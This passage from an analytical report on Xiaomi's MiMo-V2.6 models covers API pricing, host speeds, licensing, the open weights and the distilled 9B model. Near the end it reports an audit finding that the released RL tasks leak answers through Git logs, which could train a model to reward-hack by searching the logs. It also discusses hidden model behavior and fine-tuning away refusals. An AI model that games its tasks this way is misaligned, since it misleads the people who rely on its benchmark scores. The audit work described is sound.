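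| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | $0.14 | $0.0028 | $0.28 | $0.12 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | $0.15 | $0.015 | $0.60 | $0.28 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $0.435 | $0.0036 | $0.87 | $0.34 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | – | $10.00 | at least $2.00 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-UltraSpeed | $4.35 | $0.036 | $8.70 | $3.39 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | $3.90 |
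| Kimi K3, run by Relace | $0.652 | $0.45 | $13.00 | $5.90 |

The $2.00 for GPT-6.1 Sol is what the job would cost if cached input were free.

The price of new input, which sellers tend to advertise first, is a poor guide to the cost of agent work. Relace charges only 1.5 times as much as Xiaomi for new input, but the job costs 17 times as much there because Relace charges far more for cached tokens.

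At launch, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which overtook MiMo on the Intelligence Index, cost more than 11 times as much as MiMo-V2.6-Pro for this job. Its price may have fallen since. On 5 November, just after Moonshot released the weights, *PrimaLabs API Pricing* (2026) listed $0.40 as the lowest input price at other hosts, slightly less than Xiaomi charges for MiMo-V2.6-Pro input. We can't tell how much of the gap remained without that host's prices for output and cached input.

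### Cost per task

The example gives every model the same number of tokens, but one model may need 200,000 tokens for a task that another solves in 50,000. Artificial Analysis accounts for this by adding up the cost of the tokens each model uses in the company's tests. It divides the cost of each evaluation by the number of tasks, then averages the results using the weights of the Intelligence Index. The calculation includes reasoning tokens and the cache discount.

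By this measure, Pro costs an average of $0.13 per task. This figure is more informative than the token price because it reflects how long the model reasons and how often it reprocesses its history. But it averages short factual questions with long agent jobs, so someone who uses Pro only for large programming tasks will probably pay more per task. It also counts failed attempts as tasks, so giving up early lowers a model's average cost.

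新智元 compares MiMo's $0.13 per task with $3.74 for Grok 4.7, which has the same index score, and concludes that MiMo is almost 30 times cheaper. Artificial Analysis publishes the same figure for MiMo. The Grok figure is second-hand but plausible. Franzen links to a VentureBeat article whose headline describes Grok 4.7's prices as affordable but warns about its high token use. If Grok's output tokens cost as much as GPT-6.1 Sol's, 11.5 times the price of Pro's, and output made up most of the bill, Grok would need only about 2.5 times as many tokens as Pro to be 29 times as expensive. The $3.74 probably applies to one reasoning setting, and a lower one might cost much less.

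Xiaomi makes a broader claim, which IT之家 repeats, that its prices are 1/20 to 1/60 those of equally intelligent foreign models. Token prices alone don't support this for GPT-6.1 Sol, whose new input costs 4.6 times as much as Pro's. If Xiaomi means cost per task, the foreign models would have to cost between $2.60 and $7.80 per task, a range that includes Grok's reported figure.

### How fast the models write

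On the evening of the release, Franzen quoted an Artificial Analysis figure of about 134 tokens a second for Pro. By 22 September, Artificial Analysis showed 51.3, less than half the earlier figure and below the average of 67 for similar models.

The first measurements probably came when the service was new and had few customers, and Pro slowed down as more people shared the machines. Artificial Analysis may also have been measuring a different host. A change of method within a day is unlikely.

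Xiaomi's descriptions of UltraSpeed suggest that the lower figure is Pro's normal speed. 新智元 gives UltraSpeed's usual speed as 500 tokens a second and says it is up to ten times as fast as Pro, which would put Pro at about 50. The previous section used the launch-day speed to estimate that one agent could write 40,000 tokens of a 3D world in five minutes. At 51.3 tokens a second, it could write about 15,000.

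The host can matter even more. *MiMo-V2.6-Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026), also from ModelIndex.ai, compares eight companies that run Flash. These were the prices and speeds of seven of them on 4 December (the eighth, Makora, gave no measurable output):

| Host | New input | Cached input | Output | Example job | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Featherless | $0.063 | $0.013 | $0.20 | $0.17 | 563 |
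| Cohere | $0.14 | $0.003 | $0.28 | $0.12 | 164 |
| DeepInfra | $0.14 | $0.003 | $0.28 | $0.12 | 123 |
| Tenstorrent | $0.165 | $0.004 | $0.33 | $0.15 | 89 |
| Venice | $0.14 | $0.003 | $0.28 | $0.12 | 65 |
| Darkbloom | $0.10 | $0.003 | $0.28 | – | 30 |
| Xiaomi | $0.14 | $0.003 | $0.28 | $0.12 | 29 |

Xiaomi's own service was the slowest, at 29 tokens a second. It takes 57 minutes to generate the example job's 100,000 output tokens, compared with 10 minutes at Cohere for the same price. Featherless has the lowest price for new input, but the job costs over a third more there than at Xiaomi because cached input is more expensive. Darkbloom accepts only 66,000 tokens at a time, which is too few for a long agent job.

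ModelIndex.ai measures speed with prompts of about 10,000 tokens and replies of about 200, and reports the median over three weeks. At 563 tokens a second, Featherless finishes a 200-token reply in about a third of a second, so the test doesn't show whether the host can keep up that speed for an hour. Featherless had also been on the list for only nine days. The requests go through OpenRouter, so customers who connect to a host directly may see different speeds.

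Prices for Flash are still falling. The lowest price for new input fell from $0.12 in early October to $0.063 on 4 December, the day Featherless cut its price by more than a third. The lowest prices for Pro that day were $0.387 for input and $0.783 for output, about a tenth below Xiaomi's own prices.

### How UltraSpeed works

Xiaomi first offered UltraSpeed for V2.5-Pro in June. *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* reports that the model passed 1,000 tokens a second, which Xiaomi describes as a first for a trillion-parameter model, and peaked at about 1,200. Gizchina (2026) reports that it ran on one standard eight-GPU server. UltraSpeed combined the 4-bit experts and drafting network described earlier with software from Xiaomi's partner TileRT, which kept the GPU cores running continuously to avoid the short delay before each new operation.

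新智元 writes that V2.6's UltraSpeed isn't quantised, meaning Xiaomi didn't round the parameters to gain speed. Xiaomi had already trained V2.6 to work with 4-bit experts, so the claim may only mean that the fast version needs no further rounding.

The drafting network may also explain why 新智元 gives a usual speed of 500 tokens a second and a peak of 1,000. The main model accepts more of the drafted tokens in web code than in conversation. At the average lengths given earlier for the fast edition of V2.5-Pro, a server that makes 159 passes a second would write

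159 × 6.3 ≈ 1,000 tokens of web code

or

159 × 3.2 ≈ 510 tokens of conversation

in that time. This would also account for the two speed-ups in circulation. Xiaomi advertises "up to 20 times" Pro's speed, and 新智元 says up to ten. Taking Pro's speed as 50, the peak is 20 times as fast and the usual speed ten times.

These speeds all come from Xiaomi's own announcements and demonstrations, and the detailed figures are for V2.5. An outside test of V2.6's UltraSpeed would need to include several kinds of text and be run at a busy time of day.

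新智元 writes that UltraSpeed costs three times as much as Pro, but Xiaomi's November price list shows it at ten times Pro's price. Three times was the price of V2.5's UltraSpeed during a limited-time trial, and Xiaomi kept that price when it extended the trial. 新智元 may have repeated the old figure, or Xiaomi may have raised the price after the launch.

A high price makes sense for a service like this. Most hosts process many customers' requests in the same pass, so the customers share the cost of moving the parameters through the processor. Serving one customer very fast usually means putting fewer requests into each pass, so each request accounts for a larger share of the machine's cost.

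On the example job, UltraSpeed costs $3.05 more than Pro. At 500 tokens a second, it writes the 100,000 tokens in just over three minutes instead of 32. That is about $6 for each hour of waiting saved, which is worth paying if a programmer is waiting for the result, but not for a job that runs overnight. UltraSpeed saves less time on jobs that spend much of their time running tests or loading web pages, because a faster model doesn't speed those up.

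IT之家's *小米 MiMo：Token Plan 的 Pro / Max 套餐限时支持 UltraSpeed 超高速推理模型* (2026) reports that, from 19 November, Xiaomi also included UltraSpeed for a limited time in the Pro and Max tiers of its Token Plan, which give subscribers a quota of tokens. Xiaomi suggests using it for automated trading, live fraud and risk checks, scientific research and coding help as the user types. In trading and risk checks, speed can matter more than the cost of tokens because a late answer may be useless.

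### When Flash is enough

Like Pro, Flash has a million-token context window and accepts images, audio and video. TechNode reports that customers moving to Flash from V2.5 get a default output limit of 131,072 tokens per reply, four times the old one. Flash is less reliable than Pro mainly on the hardest work. It scored only slightly lower on most of Xiaomi's coding and office tests, but much lower on difficult security tasks.

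New input and output cost about a third as much on Flash as on Pro. Cached input costs 78% as much on Flash, so agents that reread a lot save slightly less. The example job costs $0.12 on Flash and $0.34 on Pro, a ratio of 2.7. If both models use the same number of tokens and a program can check the result, Flash is cheaper per finished job unless Pro succeeds more than 2.7 times as often. In Xiaomi's results, Pro does so only on ExploitGym, the harder of the two tests of developing exploits.

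The comparison changes when a person has to check each attempt. If checking an attempt takes $5 of someone's time, the cost per solved DeepSWE task is:

| Model | Tokens | Checking | Success rate | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $0.34 | $5.00 | 71.9% | $7.43 |
| Flash | $0.12 | $5.00 | 67.9% | $7.55 |

Pro becomes the cheaper choice once a check costs more than about $3.50, which pays for a few minutes of a programmer's time. Both models are so cheap that token prices often matter less than the time people spend on failures.

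Flash is therefore best suited to large numbers of fairly simple tasks whose results are easy to check. Franzen describes it as a model for high-volume work, and 新智元 recommends it to companies that run tens of thousands of office tasks a day. Sorting a million customer emails, with 500 tokens to read and 50 to write for each, would cost $84 with Flash and $261 with Pro, or half as much with batch requests. Batch requests are less useful for agents, because each step has to wait for the previous step's result.

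A user who chooses Flash for its speed should check the host first. Xiaomi's service ran Flash at 29 tokens a second in December, slower than the 51.3 measured for Pro in September, though the two testers may have used different methods. Other hosts have run Flash much faster.

Franzen ranks MiMo's Flash as the second-cheapest major frontier model available through an API. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, which is similarly cheap, costs slightly more for new input, about twice as much for output and five times as much for cached input. The example job costs more than twice as much on it. ModelIndex.ai also lists audio input for MiMo's Flash but not for MiniMax's. MiniMax's model might need fewer attempts on a particular company's work, so the company can't choose between them on price alone. Both cost so little that it could try a few hundred of its own tasks on each.

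### Do the prices cover Xiaomi's costs?

The best evidence that Xiaomi's prices cover the cost of running the models is that other companies charge about the same. Three other hosts sell Flash at exactly Xiaomi's price, and at least one sells Pro for less. Doubleword charges $0.44 for input and $0.87 for output on V2.5-Pro, which is as large as V2.6-Pro, and half that for batch requests. These companies have no phone business to pay for losses on AI. They might still sell below cost for a while to attract customers, and they don't have to recover what Xiaomi spent on training.

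In November, the host PrimaLabs charged $4.00 for Pro's input and $8.00 for its output, about nine times Xiaomi's prices. This is weak evidence that Xiaomi's prices are too low, because PrimaLabs may be charging extra for speed. It ran another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 298 tokens a second.

The cost of the reinforcement-learning run gives more reason for doubt. Generating one Pro rollout cost Xiaomi about $1.52. A customer running a job of the same length, 150,000 tokens, would pay $0.13 if every token were billed at the output price, plus about $0.03 in cached input for rereading the history over 100 steps. Xiaomi would therefore charge about $0.16 for work that cost it more than nine times as much during training.

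Much of that gap may come from how training works. The $1.52 includes the rollouts that Xiaomi discarded and the extra computation for resuming unfinished ones after each update. It also seems to be based on a price of $5 to $8 per GPU-hour, whereas MiniMax rented older GPUs for about $2. If Xiaomi had paid $2 per GPU-hour and discarded half of its rollouts, each rollout it generated would have cost between $0.19 and $0.30. That is still more than the customer pays, but the difference is small enough that a more efficient public service could break even.

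So Xiaomi's prices are probably close to the cost of running the models, and the company is probably a long way from recovering the cost of making them. If it kept 10 cents from every example job, it would need 26 million jobs to pay for Pro's reinforcement-learning run alone. It also gives away some services, including speech generation and, for now, storing text in the cache, which suggests it currently cares more about gaining users than about profit. It would have trouble raising prices by much later, because customers could switch to another host offering the same model.

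## What is open: licence, weights and training resources

Xiaomi published the MiMo-V2.6 weights under the MIT licence, one of the least restrictive in common use, so other companies can sell access to the models. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that Xiaomi released the small 9B model and resources for reinforcement-learning research at the same time. Xiaomi did not release the pre-training data or most of the training tasks, so outsiders can run and change the finished models but can't rebuild them from scratch.

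### What Xiaomi published

| Part | Published | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of Pro and Flash | Yes | On Hugging Face since 21 September |
| 9B distilled model | Yes | On Hugging Face since 21 September |
| Reinforcement-learning software | Yes | The training framework and the mini-harnesses |
| Technical report | Yes | With the weights, then as a preprint in October |
| Training log | Partly | Scores, costs and task mix, with coded dataset names |
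| Training tasks and their checkers | Partly | About 7,000 tasks, plus about 1,000 in music |
| Base models | Not at release | Xiaomi had published them for V2.5 |
| Versions from just before reinforcement learning | Not at release | – |
| Pre-training data | No | Xiaomi describes only the kinds of material |

The model entries are based on the *MiMo-V2.6* collection on Hugging Face as it stood about an hour after the upload, and the software and task entries follow Xiaomi's list in the *MiMo-V2.6* report.

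Few users will miss the base models. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Series* page on Hugging Face shows about 442,000 downloads for the finished V2-Flash and 130 for its base model. But researchers who want to try a different kind of later training now have to start from a model that has already had Xiaomi's. The V2.5-Pro base model is a partial substitute, since Xiaomi probably built V2.6-Pro on the same text model.

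The missing versions from just before reinforcement learning are a bigger loss for research, because outsiders need them to measure what the run changed.

The released tasks are a small part of what the main run used. Thirty steps of 1,568 prompts make about 47,000 prompts per model. This is how the released tasks compare, if the reported shares of each field held throughout the run:

| Field | Prompts in one run | Released tasks | Ratio |
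|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 32,000 | 3,000 | 9% |
| Visual design | 6,100 | 2,000 | 33% |
| General tool use | 5,600 | 1,000 | 18% |
| Security | 1,900 | 1,000 | 53% |
| Context following | 1,400 | 0 | 0% |

The ratios are only a guide to scale, because the run may have used some tasks more than once and Xiaomi doesn't say that all the released tasks come from it. Coding has the lowest ratio of the four released fields, perhaps because Xiaomi licensed some of its coding tasks from data vendors and may not have the right to release them.

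"Open-weight" is a more accurate label for Pro and Flash than "open source", which news reports often apply to the whole release. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, requires detailed information about an AI system's training data and the code used to train it. Xiaomi describes its data in categories such as web pages, books, papers and code, which is much too general to meet the data requirement.

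### What the MIT licence allows

The MIT licence lets anyone use, copy, change, publish and sell the licensed material. Anyone who passes on copies must include Xiaomi's copyright notice and the text of the licence. The licence also excludes any warranty, so a company can't expect compensation from Xiaomi if its MiMo agent deletes the wrong files.

Franzen points out that a business can fine-tune the model and put it into production without paying Xiaomi. The business doesn't have to publish its changes or tell its customers which model they are using. When Xiaomi released V2.5 under the same licence, it confirmed that commercial use and further training need no additional permission.

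Some other open-weight models come with conditions on their use. Artificial Analysis has separate labels for models whose licences limit commercial use and models whose licences forbid it. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has neither label. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 under a modified MIT licence, which requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. This affects only a few large companies. Developers can change their terms between versions, so a company should read the licence that comes with the exact weights it plans to use.

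The MIT licence doesn't mention patents, whereas the Apache 2.0 licence, which Alibaba used for its Qwen3 models, explicitly grants the right to use contributors' patents. The MIT licence also gives no assurance that Xiaomi had permission to use its training data. Because the 9B model started as Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, anyone who redistributes it should check Alibaba's terms as well.

Permission to change Pro is worth little without a lot of hardware. Ordinary training with AdamW takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's records. For 1.02 trillion parameters that is

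1.02 trillion × 16 bytes ≈ 16 terabytes

or the memory of about 116 Nvidia H200 GPUs, before counting the text the model trains on. Cheaper methods leave the original weights alone and train a small set of additional ones, and most companies that adapt Pro will probably use one of those.

### Why Hugging Face shows 524B

Hugging Face lists Pro at 524 billion parameters and Flash at 159 billion, about half their real size. This is probably because the experts are stored in a 4-bit format. Two 4-bit parameters fit into one 8-bit byte, and the site seems to count each byte as one parameter. The site lists V2-Flash, which has the same number of parameters as V2.6-Flash, at its full 310 billion.

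The numbers fit this explanation well. If the site counts the experts at half their number and everything else in full, then for Pro, in billions:

experts + rest = 1,020

experts / 2 + rest = 524

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 992 billion parameters in the experts and 28 billion in the rest. That agrees with the roughly one trillion expert parameters implied by Pro's published dimensions. The same calculation for Flash gives 302 billion and 8 billion.

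### What it takes to run them

At exactly 4 bits per parameter, Pro would take up 510 gigabytes and Flash 155. The real files should be somewhat larger, because the experts also need their shared scales and the other parts probably use 8 or 16 bits per parameter:

| | Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters at 4 bits | 510 GB | 155 GB |
| With scales and more precise parts | 555–585 GB | 168–176 GB |
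| Stored history of a million-token conversation | 51 GB | 23 GB |

Pro therefore needs a server. The vLLM project's guide to MiMo-V2.5-Pro specifies eight H200s, which have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total. The 8-bit weights of V2.5-Pro take up more than 1,000 gigabytes, leaving room for one or two conversations of a million tokens. V2.6-Pro would leave room for about ten on the same server. Four H200s have 564 gigabytes, which would barely hold V2.6-Pro's weights and leave almost no room for conversations.

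Flash should fit on two H200s, with room for about four full-length conversations. It may also run on desktop machines. One user on Nvidia's developer forum ran the 310-billion-parameter V2.5 on two DGX Sparks, small computers with 128 gigabytes of memory each. The 9B model takes up about 18 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a single good graphics card can run it.

Users also need software that supports the model's unusual attention layout. vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for running language models, worked with V2.5-Pro when it came out, according to The Standard's *Xiaomi open sources MiMo V25 Pro model under MIT license topping benchmarks*. Chips from seven makers, including AMD, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba's T-Head, also worked with it at release. But the regular version of vLLM did not yet support the model, so users had to install a special build, according to vLLM's guide.

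V2.6 keeps most of that design but adds the 4-bit experts and a new drafting network. Older chips without built-in support for the 4-bit format can still convert the numbers as they run, but they gain less speed from the format. Tenstorrent, which designs its own AI chips, is among the companies that host Flash, so the model presumably doesn't require Nvidia chips.

Running Pro yourself saves money only if the server is busy. If each GPU rents for $2 an hour, eight cost $16. The example job from the discussion of prices costs $0.34 on Xiaomi's service, so the server would have to finish

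$16 / $0.34 ≈ 47 jobs an hour

to break even, day and night. At 100,000 output tokens per job, that is about 1,300 tokens a second across all its users. A company with a few dozen programmers who go home in the evening won't reach that, and H200s often cost more than $2. Most organisations that run Pro themselves will do so because they want control over the model or their data.

### How Xiaomi made the 9B model

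Xiaomi made the 9B model by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on MiMo's output in four fields:

| Field | Total tokens | Tokens the model learned to write |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 23.2 billion | 7.3 billion |
| General work | 22.0 billion | 5.7 billion |
| Visual design | 21.2 billion | 9.4 billion |
| Security | 11.0 billion | 4.8 billion |
| **All fields** | **77.4 billion** | **27.2 billion** |

The remaining tokens are context for the model to respond to, such as task descriptions and tool results. Xiaomi's list of released resources doesn't include this material, but others could produce something similar with Pro. Generating 27.2 billion tokens would cost about $24,000 at Xiaomi's output price, plus the cost of input and failed attempts.

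Xiaomi then took the distilled model and ran reinforcement learning separately in each field, using the released tasks. These are the scores at each stage, in percent:

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-9B | After distillation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding** | | | |
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.0 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 44.6 | 47.6 |
| MiMo Code Bench (mini) | 19.5 | 51.6 | 59.9 |
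| **Security** | | | |
| MiMo Cyber Bench (mini) | 5.7 | 31.3 | 47.0 |
| **General work** | | | |
| AutomationBench | 5.0 | 30.3 | 33.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 27.0 | 37.1 | 52.8 |
| Toolathlon-Verified | 25.9 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| OfficeQA Pro | 9.0 | 19.5 | 24.8 |
| JobBench | 2.6 | 18.3 | 25.2 |
| MiMo General Bench (mini) | 28.5 | 62.2 | 70.6 |
| **Visual design** | | | |
| MiMo Visual Coding (mini) | 61.7 | 64.0 | 72.4 |

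Scores rose at both stages on all 11 tests. Distillation, which copies a stronger model, added 16 points on average, about two-thirds of the improvement, and reinforcement learning added another 7.5. In web design, reinforcement learning added more than distillation, 8.4 points compared with 2.3. Xiaomi also tried the music tasks, and its internal score for composition rose from 45.7 to 52.5.

The scores in the last column come from four different models, one for each field. The 9B model on Hugging Face is the distilled version, whose scores are in the middle column.

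Xiaomi created the four "mini" tests, which use the same kind of tasks as the training. Reinforcement learning raised scores by an average of 10 points on these tests and 6 points on the seven public tests, or about 4 points on the public tests without Terminal-Bench. Xiaomi ran each of the general tests only once, so the gains of 2.8 points on AutomationBench and Toolathlon could be due to chance. The gains on the public tests are still the better guide to what another team would get on its own tasks.

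The 9B model does surprisingly well against V2.5-Pro, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. After reinforcement learning, it scored 33.1 on AutomationBench, compared with 16.0 for V2.5-Pro, and both scored about 25 on JobBench. V2.5-Pro was well ahead on Toolathlon, by 49.1 to 38.0. AutomationBench may depend mainly on behaviours a small model can learn from examples, such as checking a company's rules before changing a record. I would not conclude from these results that the 9B model is better at office work overall.

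Xiaomi credits both the training tasks and the strong starting point for the gains from reinforcement learning. It didn't run reinforcement learning on the original Qwen3.5-9B, which would have shown how much the starting point matters. Other researchers can now run that experiment, because everything it requires is available.

A team can't use the 9B model to study everything in the main run. The model has no experts and therefore no router, so a team can't use it to test whether freezing the router was the right choice. Testing what Xiaomi learned about scale would also require much larger batches and far more GPUs.

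### What outsiders found in the released tasks

Outsiders who used the released tasks have found leaks in them. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, a post of 14 November by CMLKevin and Sun (2026), reports that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released for V2.6 leaked information through their Git logs. It links to a post on the subject by the testing firm Vals AI, which may be the source of the figure. The Avalon-M1 team had found leaks in only 19% of the coding tasks it examined.

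The two figures may measure different things. The Avalon-M1 team counted only full implementations, but a Git log can also leak hints that make a task easier without giving away the answer, such as a message naming the function a developer changed. CMLKevin and Sun don't say how they define a leak, so the two-thirds could include many such hints.

Either figure is a problem for anyone who trains on the tasks as they are, because the training could reward the model for searching the log. This could also have affected Xiaomi's own results for the 9B model, which scored 5 points higher on SWE-bench Verified after reinforcement learning. Xiaomi has reported that the official copies of that benchmark contained later fixes, so a model that had learned to search the log would have an advantage if those fixes were still there during the test. Repeating the training on cleaned tasks would show how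 much of the gain remains.

CMLKevin and Sun want to audit environments for Chinese laboratories, and their post asks for partners and donations, so they have an interest in showing that the problem is serious. People can still check their claim by downloading the released tasks and reading the logs, but nobody outside Xiaomi can do this for the tasks it did not release.

### Privacy and independence

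The open release allowed outsiders to find leaks that Xiaomi's own screening had missed. With the weights, they can also rerun benchmarks, examine the model's internals and test how it behaves when it has a chance to cheat.

A second benefit is privacy. An agent's requests to the model can contain source code, emails and anything else the agent has read. Franzen notes that organisations with rules against Chinese servers will find it difficult to use Xiaomi's service. They can instead run the model on their own machines or pay a host in another country, although that host could see their data.

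The weights can't send anything to Xiaomi by themselves, but an agent with internet access can send data out, and nobody has a reliable method for proving that a model contains no hidden behavior. A hospital or ministry running the model on its own hardware would therefore still want to limit what the agent can reach, as it should with any model.

Users with a copy of the weights can also keep running the model if Xiaomi withdraws it. When Xiaomi switched off V2.5 on its own service, customers who had already tested their products with it had to move to a new model or find another host. For a scientist who needs the same model for two years, keeping access to it may be the most important benefit of open weights.

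### Safeguards and misuse

The same freedom helps people who want to do harm. They can fine-tune a downloaded model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and no company sees what they ask it to do. A provider that serves a closed model can watch for attacks, block accounts and fix weaknesses after launch. Xiaomi can do none of this for copies it doesn't run, and it can't recall them.

The concern is greatest in computer security, because Xiaomi trained the models to reproduce known flaws in real software. In the benchmark results discussed earlier, Pro was well behind the closed models at developing exploits but probably ahead of Kimi K3. Its release may therefore have given attackers a better tool than any they could download before.

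Comparing scores alone makes open models look safer than they are. Closed models are more capable, but their developers restrict and monitor them, so an attacker may get more help from a weaker model that never refuses. Closed models also have only a short lead, which the UK AI Security Institute estimated at four to seven months.

The 9B model's score on Xiaomi's small security test rose from 5.7% to 47.0% after distillation and then training on the kind of tasks that Xiaomi released. The release therefore includes a working method for making a small, cheap model better at such tasks. The harm is probably limited, because the tasks involve flaws that are already public, and reproducing a flaw from a description is much easier than finding a new one or building a complete attack. Defenders need the same skill to check whether their systems are vulnerable and whether a repair works.

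I think the benefits of releasing V2.6 were probably greater than the risks, mainly because other open models were not far behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro followed within weeks. But Xiaomi published no tests of misuse. It could have measured how easily fine-tuning removes the model's refusals, and how much the unrestricted model helps a person with little training carry out an attack. Those tests matter more for open weights than for a hosted model because they have to be done before the upload.

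Xiaomi may have had few people to do them. CMLKevin and Sun estimate that each of the main Chinese AI companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They write that project leaders prefer to put senior researchers on capabilities, and that companies see delays to development as too costly. The estimate is rough and isn't specific to Xiaomi.

Governments can't recall the V2.6 weights either, because people abroad already have copies. In October China drafted export controls on AI technology that could affect Xiaomi's later models. For example, they could delay a release if the company first needed a licence to upload the weights to a foreign site.
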